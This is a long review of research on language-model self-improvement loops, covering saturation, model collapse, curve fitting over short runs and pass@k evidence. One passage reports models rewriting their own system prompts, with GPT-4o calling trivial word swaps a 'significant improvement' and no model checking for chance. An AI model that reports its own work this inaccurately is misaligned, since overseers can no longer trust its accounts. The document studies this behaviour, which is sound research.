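The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The question's reward is 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|, where *p̂* is the share of answers that match the label, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers match the label. After training on this reward, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and trains the Solver to give that label. The next round starts from the updated Challenger and Solver.

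This procedure does not verify that the most common answer is correct. If five of ten answers are 12 and the correct answer is 15, the Solver trains on 12.

The paper's first version reports these averages on math benchmarks:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |

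The first round produced 84 percent of the total gain for the smaller model and 76 percent for the larger. Some of that gain did not depend on training the Challenger, since the 4-billion-parameter Solver's score rose to 44.36 when it was trained on questions from an untrained Challenger.

The labels got worse as the questions got harder. Using GPT-4o as a reference, Huang and colleagues found that 79 percent of the labels were correct in the first round and 63 percent in the third. When they ran the loop longer, every model size they tried eventually got worse, though larger models took longer to decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three.

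### Why self-training runs out

Two theories from 2024 explain this pattern of a large first gain followed by little more. Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, defined the *generation–verification gap*. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers that a model *f* produces, and let *f_w* be the same model after a verifier has reweighted its answers, for example by discarding those it rejects. The gap is

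gap = *J*(*f_w*) − *J*(*f*).

Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly and, when checking its own answers, accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the incorrect ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are then correct, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's original accuracy is about 17 points. If training copied the accepted answers perfectly, one round would raise the model's accuracy by that gap. If the model accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however much data the loop generates. Song and colleagues found that the gap closed after two or three rounds of self-training, and that there was little or no gap for factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

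Audrey Huang and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, described self-training as *sharpening*. A base model *π* gives many possible responses to a prompt *x*, and *y\**(*x*) is the one it considers most probable. Finding that response can take many samples, so self-training concentrates probability on it in advance. They call a new model *π̂* sharpened, up to small tolerances *ε* and *δ*, if

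Pr[*π̂*(*y\**(*x*) | *x*) ≥ 1 − *δ*] ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where the outer probability is over prompts. For methods that sample and then train on the best samples, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/*π*(*y\**(*x*) | *x*).

The yes-or-no test above is a simple case of sharpening. The model stopped at 70 because its most common answer was wrong on 30 questions, and giving that answer more often could not fix them. R-Zero's labels are the Solver's own most common answers, so in theory it should gain quickly and then stop. Verdicts from a checker can take a loop further because they can show that the most common answer is wrong. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, to study whether these verdicts add abilities or only make existing ones more reliable.

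Neither theory alone explains why scores later fall. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on held-out math problems peaked at 42.99 percent in round 4, then fell to 38.28 percent by round 8 and 28.93 percent by the end. Over the same period, the average number of distinct correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Scores for five other loops also rose, leveled off and declined within 15 rounds. One of these loops, Absolute Zero, gets its answers from Python, so wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation.

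### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to batches of training data that contain less and less that is new. They measure this with a quantity called *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a small language model of 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then use it to score the next batch by how hard the text is to predict. If *ℓ*(*D*) is the average negative log-probability per token that this small model assigns to a batch *D*, the gain in round *t* is

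*C_t* = *ℓ*(*D_t*) − *ℓ*(*D_{t−1}*).

If the new batch is no harder to predict than the old one, *C_t* is zero or negative. When the small model fits the old batch exactly, *C_t* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new batch from the old (how different they are) plus the change in entropy (how varied each batch is).

In the 15-round run, *C_t* reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four ordinary warning signs, including text variety and reward variance, fluctuated without signaling the decline. Across all six loops, *C_t* fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping a loop once *C_t* had stayed below that threshold for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.32 percent, compared with 39.01 percent without the rule. This was within 0.83 points of the accuracy from the best checkpoint chosen by test score.

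The gain varies between rounds because it depends on the batch and on what the loop has already produced. A type of problem that is new in one round is part of the baseline in the next. As the solver improves, a problem can go from too hard to learn from, to useful, to trivial. Liu and colleagues measured learnable information in a loop with three kinds of coding task like those in Absolute Zero, and found that it varied substantially between rounds for all three. Reward formulas keep problems at a suitable difficulty, but a hard problem may contain nothing that helps the solver with other problems.

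*C_t* works better as a warning than as a measure of progress. Gibberish unlike the previous batch would score well because it is hard to predict. A zero is also ambiguous, because a loop can score zero either by repeating itself or by getting narrower. Suppose one batch uses eight kinds of solution equally often and the next uses only four of them, again equally often. The divergence is one bit and the entropy falls by one bit, so *C_t* is zero even though the loop has lost half its kinds of solution. This matches the narrowing in the 15-round run.

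After the loop stopped producing gains, Wang and colleagues halted it and added outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong. The model's math average rose by a further 2.12 points, so it could still learn, but the loop lacked suitable training material.

### Model collapse and the conflicting results

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models that train on text generated by earlier models. In its review of self-improvement, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats model collapse as a separate obstacle from unreliable self-evaluation, because it comes from the data and would affect even a model with perfect knowledge of itself.

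A short calculation shows why unselected text is such poor training material. When a model trains on a text *y*, it moves in the direction that makes *y* more probable, ∇ log *p*(*y*). Averaged over texts drawn from the model itself, this is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇ 1 = 0.

At the start of each round the average update is zero, so the actual updates are sampling error. These errors accumulate, and rare kinds of text disappear first because a finite sample often misses them. The same thing happens if one fits a bell curve to 100 random points, draws 100 new points from it, fits another curve, and so on. The expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each round and is about 37 percent of its original value after 100 rounds.

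Some studies of self-training report steady gains and others report collapse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, noticed that the two groups ran different experiments. The studies reporting gains mostly used capable models, carefully selected data and tests of particular skills, while those reporting collapse mostly used small models, unselected text and a measure of how well the model predicts its original training corpus.

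To separate these factors, they used capable models, the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, but kept the data procedure simple. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started from either an empty prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real text. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the setting, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Keeping only the text that was easy for the model to predict did not produce a gain either, nor did keeping only the moderately hard text or only the hard text.

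A control run made it unlikely that the training settings were the cause. The smaller model rose to 60.6 when trained on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's training, compared with 59.7 when trained on text it had generated. The larger model stayed at 65.3 with real text and fell to 64.5 with its own.

These drops are small and cover only three rounds, but the experiment rules out weak models as the only reason for collapse. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful self-training probably come from human-designed procedures that "inject external intelligence". Their evidence for this is indirect because they did not run any of the procedures that others report as successful. AlphaZero fits their description because people designed its search and supplied its rules. But its gains in strength came from computation that no person guided, so human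 design at the start does not have to limit a loop to what its designers know.

### A model that edited its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues reported that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had improved itself without any training procedure, and that its accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. If each session had built on the last, this would be one of the longest runs of gains by a language model.

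In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python environment in which it could read and change its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to compare its edited and unedited versions or inspect its internal activity. The software blocked gradients and optimizers, the usual tools for training, so every new value had to come from code the model wrote. Before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw an edit, the software tested it on 256 practice problems that the model could not read during the session.

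Fan and colleagues tested submitted edits on 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, using the same random seeds for both versions and a statistical test chosen in advance. The unedited model scored 57.2 percent. Of the eight sessions, the model submitted an edit in sessions 1, 2 and 8 and withdrew in the other five. The three edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, respectively, but the 0.5-point gain was not statistically significant.

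The last two gains are solid, but they did not accumulate. All eight sessions started from the original weights and differed only in their random seed, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The rising curve therefore plots three independent attempts in the order they occurred, and three such results would rise by chance one time in six. The experiment is closer to sampling several times and keeping the best result than to a loop in which each round builds on the last.

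The sessions also used outside data, since the practice problems came with reference answers. The best edit simply added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of a certain type, which by the model's account makes their memory fade faster. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, so much of the gain probably came from the model finishing answers that would otherwise have been cut off. Running an ordinary search over such settings with the same budget would show how much the model's reasoning contributed.

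Fan and colleagues tested that reasoning more directly in a second experiment. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The model was told only that some values were corrupted. It found the matrix, limited its extreme values and brought accuracy back to 33 percent. Versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed at both tasks. These results are good evidence that a large enough model can diagnose a fault in its own weights. To test whether gains accumulate, researchers would have to start each session from the weights the previous one produced.

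### Which loops meet the criterion

Several newer loops reduce the problem of stale data by adding outside data. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one copy of a model to research answers to questions that another copy writes. It uses no human questions or answers, but both copies depend on a search engine, so every round can draw on documents that people wrote. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human examples and mixes human problems into the training set. Continued gains in such loops may be valuable, but they would not show that a loop can keep improving without outside data.

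The best counterexample to early saturation is *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images without any outside image data. Its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 56.6 percent.

| Loop | What enters after the start | How long gains lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Game results under exact rules | About 300,000 training steps | Little further gain by step 700,000 |
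| Absolute Zero | Python's answers | More than 200 training steps for the larger models | Decline within 15 rounds in a later test |
| R-Zero | Nothing | One to four rounds | Decline |
| *MM-Zero* | No outside image data | Five rounds | Still rising at the last test |
| Pretraining on own text (Nakamura and colleagues) | At most 64 tokens of real text per sample | No gain | Decline over three rounds |
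| Weight editing (Fan and colleagues) | Grades based on reference answers | No successive rounds | Not tested |

A training step is much smaller than a round, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, only AlphaZero clearly sustained its gains for long, and it played games with fixed rules that determine the result exactly. Among the language-model loops, Absolute Zero comes closest to these conditions, but its gains have not lasted nearly as long. R-Zero meets the strictest version of the criterion by using no outside data, but only for at most four rounds. MM-Zero may do better, but five rounds are too few to tell whether its gains will continue or just peak later.

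## Telling levelling-off from slow growth in short runs

Most published loops run for three to ten rounds, so MM-Zero's five are typical. Over so few rounds, a loop that is about to stop improving and one that will keep improving slowly can produce nearly the same scores. Noise in the test, the difficulty of its questions and the computation used in each round also affect the shape of a short curve.

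### Three curves that agree for five rounds

Suppose a loop starts at 40 percent on some test, and *S*(*t*) is its score after *t* rounds. Three formulas all describe gains that shrink over time:

- Exponential approach to a ceiling, *S*(*t*) = 52 − 12 × 0.6^*t*. Each round closes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 52, so the loop soon plateaus.
- A power law, *S*(*t*) = 70 − 30 / (1 + *t*)^0.26. The score approaches 70, but the share of the distance that a round closes falls from 16 percent in the first round to about 1 percent in the twentieth.
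- Logarithmic growth, *S*(*t*) = 40 + 6.3 ln(1 + *t*). This formula has no ceiling, and each doubling of 1 + *t* adds about 4.4 points.

| Round | Exponential | Power law | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 49.4 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| 20 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.2 |

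These curves differ by less than 0.8 points through round 5, but the exponential and logarithmic curves are about 7 points apart by round 20. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.2 points, so five rounds of scores aren't enough to tell the curves apart. Even a researcher who knew that either the exponential or the logarithmic curve was exactly right would need about 7,400 fresh questions per round to separate them by two standard errors over the five rounds combined. In practice the curves' parameters are also unknown, which makes the problem harder.

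Ceiling estimates from early rounds are especially sensitive to small errors in the scores. The ceiling of an exponential curve is the starting score plus the first gain divided by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the second gain divided by the first. Scores of 40, 44.8 and 47.7 give an *r* of 0.6 and a ceiling of 52. If the last score is one point higher, the estimated ceiling rises to 65, and if it is one point lower, the estimate falls to 48. If it is two points higher, the second gain is larger than the first and the formula gives no ceiling. All of these errors are smaller than one standard error.

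### Getting more out of a run

Running more rounds helps the most, because the logarithmic and exponential curves separate over time. Between rounds 5 and 10, the logarithmic curve gains 3.8 points and the exponential 0.9. To detect that difference of about 3 points, researchers should score the versions of the system from rounds 5 and 10 on the same questions. If the two versions get different results on a tenth of 500 shared questions, the standard error of the gain is √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points, so the difference is about two standard errors. With a separate set of 500 questions for each version, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the difference would be only about one standard error.

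Pairing removes the variation caused by which questions are on the test, but training also varies by chance, and only rerunning the whole loop can measure that. If the scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four runs has a standard error of 1 point. Researchers should still plot the individual runs, because if each run stops improving abruptly but at a different round, the average curve will slow down gradually even though no single run did.

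Many studies don't report enough to make these comparisons. Only 46 of the 90 studies in the census by Chen and colleagues gave any measure of uncertainty for their headline results.

It is better to write down the candidate curves before the run than to choose one after seeing all the scores, when researchers can nearly always find one that fits. They can then fit each curve to the first five rounds and compare its predictions with the scores from later rounds. In the example, the three curves predict 51.9, 53.9 and 55.1 for round 10. Fixing the predictions in advance also stops researchers from ending a run when the results happen to look good.

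A close fit to the rounds used for fitting is much weaker evidence. Researchers usually report it as *R*², the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for. An exponential fitted to the exact values of the logarithmic curve from round 0 to round 10 has an *R*² of 0.996, but its ceiling is about 56, a score that the logarithmic curve passes in round 12.

### A model that predicts exponential convergence

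There is at least one theoretical reason to expect the exponential shape. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied how the generation–verification gap changes as a model trains on answers it has selected itself.

They measure both sides of the gap as uncertainty. The solver's uncertainty, *U_s*, is the average negative log-probability of an answer that the model samples. The verifier's uncertainty, *U_v*, is the same quantity for an answer that the model selects. To select one, the model writes 16 answers, scores them, discards those with low scores and keeps the one it finds most probable per token. The gap is *G* = *U_s* − *U_v*. Training on the selected answers lowers both uncertainties, and the model assumes that a force *E*, which increases with the gap, drives both changes:

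d*U_s*/d*t* = −*αE* and d*U_v*/d*t* = −*βE*, with *α* > *β*.

Sun and colleagues approximate the force by a straight line, *E* ≈ *kG* − *b*. Subtracting the second equation from the first then gives

d*G*/d*t* = −(*α* − *β*)(*kG* − *b*),

and the solution is an exponential,

*G*(*t*) = *δ* e^(−*k*(*α* − *β*)*t*) + *b*/*k*,

where *δ* is the initial gap minus *b*/*k*. The solver's uncertainty falls toward a limit at the same rate. In other words, the model learns from the difference between its typical answers and its selected ones, and learning slows as that difference shrinks.

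The ceiling in this theory follows from the assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier (*α* > *β*). Each time the gap closes by one unit, the solver's uncertainty falls by *α*/(*α* − *β*) units. Because the gap stays positive, the total fall can't exceed *α*/(*α* − *β*) times the initial gap, whatever formula one chooses for *E*. The formula affects only how fast the solver approaches its ceiling. If *E* were proportional to *G*², for example, the gap would shrink according to a power law. If the verifier improved as quickly as the solver, which the theory rules out, the gap would stay the same and the loop could keep learning.

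To test the theory, Sun and colleagues trained four small models, mainly on math problems, for ten epochs (passes through the training problems). For Phi-4-mini, the exponential fitted the uncertainties with an *R*² above 0.9 in all four settings. Plots of the gap against its rate of change were also close to a straight line, as the approximation requires. During training, the model's accuracy on the practice problems rose from 30.3 to 45.1 percent for MATH (competition problems) and from 73.4 to 88.5 percent for GSM8K (grade-school problems).

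This is decent evidence that the gains slow in a regular way, but weak evidence that they follow an exponential. Sun and colleagues did not compare the exponential with a power law or a logarithm, and the example above shows how easily an exponential can reach an *R*² of 0.9 on data that don't follow one. They suggest estimating the rate from the first few epochs and using it to decide how long to train. The gap should come within *ε* of its limit after ln(*δ*/*ε*) / (*k*(*α* − *β*)) epochs. Forecasting later epochs this way would test the theory much better than the published fits, which use all ten epochs.

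A more serious weakness is that the fit uses the model's uncertainty rather than its accuracy. In most settings the two moved in opposite directions, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.99. But for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, the correlation was slightly positive, about 0.17. After several epochs its accuracy and uncertainty were falling together, probably because it was selecting wrong answers to which it assigned high probability. Uncertainty can therefore approach a limit smoothly even while the model is getting worse.

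*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) shows how misleading this can be for ordinary text. Over eleven generations of training on its own output, a model's perplexity on that output (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) rose briefly and then fell from 44.5 to 13.1, with smaller and smaller drops near the end. That curve alone could be mistaken for healthy convergence, because it doesn't show that question marks became 92 percent rarer over the same period, parenthetical remarks 57 percent rarer and subjunctives 53 percent rarer.

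### What a few more rounds revealed

None of the three curves in the example ever falls. But real loops often decline, as R-Zero did after round 4 in the 15-round run by Wang and colleagues, and a short run can end before the decline starts.

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own correct solutions to questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and compared two older methods with a new one. STaR generates one solution to each question and keeps it if the answer is right. ReST^EM generates ten and keeps all the correct ones. The new method, HSIR, also recovers some failed solutions. If a failed solution states the right answer before going off track, HSIR cuts the reasoning at that point and prompts the model for its final answer. It then drops correct solutions that repeat themselves.

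The main experiments stopped after three rounds. Zhong and colleagues then extended the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to five. These are its accuracies in percent:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With rounds 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.10 | 35.98 | 37.78 | 38.49 | Rose, then declined |
| ReST^EM | 38.10 | 41.63 | 42.81 | 45.48 | Rose, then declined |
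| HSIR | 38.10 | 45.33 | 46.50 | 46.58 | Kept rising by smaller amounts |

ReST^EM's third gain was more than twice its second, so any of the usual curves fitted at round 3 would have predicted further growth. Instead, performance declined within two rounds. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the older methods overfitted to easily learned questions.

HSIR's results can't show that self-improvement has an upper bound. Its shrinking gains have been taken as a sign of one, and there may be one, but gains also shrink on a logarithmic curve, which has no bound. The test has 1,273 questions, so these scores have a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 18 questions. HSIR's second gain was 15 questions, and its third was one.

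Averages over three model sizes and two tasks are less noisy, but extrapolating them does not work much better. With ordinary training on correct solutions, HSIR's average gains over three rounds were 6.71, 1.52 and 0.65 points. With training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, they were 8.41, 1.30 and 1.19. If the ratio of the third gain to the second held for all later rounds, the first version would level off at about 72 percent and the second at about 86. Both started from the same models at 62.45 percent and were 2 points apart after three rounds. Most of the difference between the forecasts comes from a half-point difference in the third gain.

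Extra rounds can also change which method looks best. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a way for models to store new information in their weights. Its main results cover two rounds, but a supplementary experiment runs four settings for four rounds. The method chose what to update by module in two settings and by layer in the other two. After two rounds, the module settings had gained 7.8 and 5.2 points, while the layer settings had barely changed. By round 4, both module settings had fallen below their first-round scores, one of them from 35.1 to 11.0 percent, and the layer settings had reached their highest scores, 36.5 and 39.1 percent.

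Both layer settings lost variety between rounds 2 and 4. The number of distinct outputs among 100 samples fell from 82 to 5 in one and from 85 to 33 in the other. Loss of variety is a plausible warning that a rising score won't last, because a loop that always produces the same candidates has little left to select from. But it isn't a reliable warning, since the module setting that collapsed in round 3 still had 99 distinct outputs at that point.

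The sharpest reversal is in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a grader that marked each solution right or wrong. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 percent in about 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This single run shows that a collapse can follow a steep, clean rise, but not how common such collapses are.

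When a curve peaks can also depend on the measure. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite formal mathematical proofs to make them shorter or better organized. Most of the gains came in the first two or three rounds. One of the three measures peaked in round 2 and the other two in round 3, after which the loop leveled off or got worse. The researchers picked a separate checkpoint for each measure. That is reasonable for someone who wants a tool, but no single system achieved all the best scores, and reporting only those scores hides the later decline.

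### Tests that run out and rounds that grow

A test can make steady improvement look like a plateau. Suppose a model's ability increases by the same amount every round, and its chance of answering a question correctly follows the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is ability minus difficulty. If *x* rises from −1 to 4 in steps of one, the scores are 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent, and the loop seems to be levelling off. On a test that is four units harder, the same model scores 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 12, 27 and 50 percent, and the loop seems to be speeding up.

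Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, tries to correct for this by estimating ability and difficulty together. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model behind the index is

score = *σ*(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and *σ* is the logistic curve. With enough overlap between models and benchmarks, one can find the values that best fit all the scores at once. A loop that had used up an easy test could then still register gains on a harder one, on the same scale.

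The correction depends heavily on the choice of *σ*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that the logistic curve is a convention, that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and that the index assumes the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them, which are needed to tell whether progress is slowing or accelerating.

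Lewis gives an example from a different scale, the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, each additional 6 percentage points of success corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth in the success rate appears as exponential growth in the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5. If minutes measured capability directly, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

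Changing the tests partway through can also make progress appear to speed up. The Epoch index seems to rise faster starting in 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. But many new reasoning benchmarks appeared then too, and these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis thinks this could account for some of the apparent acceleration, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. Researchers could produce a similar effect if they switch to a harder test whenever their loop reaches the top of the old one.

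Rescaling scores without changing their order cannot turn a true absence of gain into a gain, so it is safer to ask whether round 20 beats round 10 than whether gains are shrinking. The score at which a loop levels off also matters. If a loop halves its errors every round, its score approaches 100 percent exponentially while its capability on the logistic scale rises by a nearly constant amount. Levelling off near 100 percent may therefore only mean that the test can't measure further gains. A score that settles at 52 percent levels off on both scales, and the test is a less likely cause unless its remaining questions have faulty answer keys or are far too hard. Including very hard questions from the start makes it easier to tell a limit of the test from a limit of the loop.

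A slowing loop can look steady if each round uses more computation than the last. Suppose every doubling of total computation adds 4 points, and each round doubles the total. The score then rises by 4 points a round, but the tenth round uses 512 times as much computation as the first. Plotting scores against total computation rather than rounds reveals this increase.

The amount of training data can grow in the same way, though usually by less. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, ReST^EM trained on an average of 44,700 solutions in the first round and 53,600 in the third, and HSIR's average rose from 33,600 to 38,800. The sets grew because better models solved more questions, but the larger sets may also have caused some of the improvement, since both methods retrain the original model on the latest set each round. Holding the size of the set constant would show how much the models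 improve without the extra data.

### One hundred and one rounds of rewriting

A long run isn't enough either unless someone checks what changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. In a third of the 54 experiments, Stroganov told the model to create a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant.

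Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished within ten rounds in every run. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101, and the model was still making changes at the end. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words while about 30 percent of its distinct words changed each round. In one typical step, GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", kept the same eight sections, and called the result a significant improvement.

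To find out whether such changes mattered, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers under both the old prompt and the new one. A judge that was not told which prompt had produced each answer picked the better one, then judged the pair again in the opposite order. If its choice changed, Stroganov counted the answers as indistinguishable.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
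|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

None of GPT-4o's 20 sampled changes, which ranged from the first round to the 96th, made a difference that the judge could detect. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, mostly by making them longer and less concrete. The Claude models did better, but mainly because of their first prompts. Of their six later changes, two made the answers better, two made them worse and two made no detectable difference.

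The models had no good way to detect any of this. Stroganov searched all 631 notes in which they evaluated or justified their changes under the instruction to improve. None mentioned that an apparent difference might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check.

The GPT-4o result is probably right, but the audit was not very sensitive. The judge in each case was the model that had written the prompts. A judge that picked at random between equal answers would choose the same one in both orders about half the time, so 20 reversals out of 20 mean that GPT-4o was choosing by position. That is consistent with answers of equal quality, but it would also hide a modest difference. The audit also compared each prompt only with its immediate successor, with one new answer for each. A hundred improvements too small to detect individually could still add up to a large one. Comparing the first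 prompt directly with the last, on many questions and with an independent judge, would distinguish very slow growth from no growth.

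## Whether a loop adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable

A loop can raise a model's score for many rounds without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't solve at the start. Suppose a model solves a problem once in ten attempts and training raises that to nine in ten. The gain is useful, but a loop that makes only such gains will stall once the model reliably solves everything it could occasionally solve before. To tell added abilities from added reliability, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training.

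### Pass@k

If each of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A test's pass@k is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model (the model before the training in question) solves each of ten problems 10 percent of the time, and after training it solves seven of them 60 percent of the time and never solves the other three.

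| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| 11 | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 70.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores four times as high as the base model, but with 12 or more attempts the base model is ahead. Pass@1 alone would not show that the model lost the ability to solve three problems during training.

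In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers sample *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. The unbiased estimate for one problem is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With ten answers, two of them correct, and *k* = 5, it is 56/252, so the estimate is 77.8 percent. Putting the observed rate of 2/10 into the earlier formula gives 67.2 percent, and that shortcut is too low on average.

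An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When *k* equals *n*, each problem scores 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 23 percent chance of counting as solved after 256 samples, so "unsolvable" always means unsolved with a certain number of samples.

### Where the base model catches up

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given many. On the Minerva set of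 math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 450 training steps:

| Training steps | Pass@1, practice problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
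| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on held-out ones, and lowered pass@256 by 4 points. On an easier test, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent before falling to 95.4. So the losses came mainly from continued training, and Yue and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark.

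These figures also show that a loop could improve for a long time without gaining new abilities. After 450 steps, the model's pass@1 on held-out problems was still about 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sharpening, which makes a model more often give the best answers it can already produce, could in principle close that whole gap.

The trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model had not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

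A model can easily lose the ability to solve problems it rarely gets right, because training seldom produces a correct answer to them. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem at each step in their own training runs. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, eight samples include a correct answer only about 8 percent of the time, while updates on other problems keep changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found this fragility in three repeated runs. Its remedy is to keep the model close to its original behavior on rarely solved problems.

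A flat or falling curve is informative because pass@k seems able to detect new abilities. When Yue and colleagues tested a model that had trained on solutions written by a stronger model, its curve was well above the base model's at every *k*. In a self-improvement loop, those solutions would count as outside data.

### Lucky answers and unlucky samples

A model that cannot solve a problem can still get credit by guessing the answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues took 1,024 samples per problem, and a program that guessed uniformly at random that many times would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Models don't guess uniformly, but guessing probably favors the base model, because its answers are more varied.

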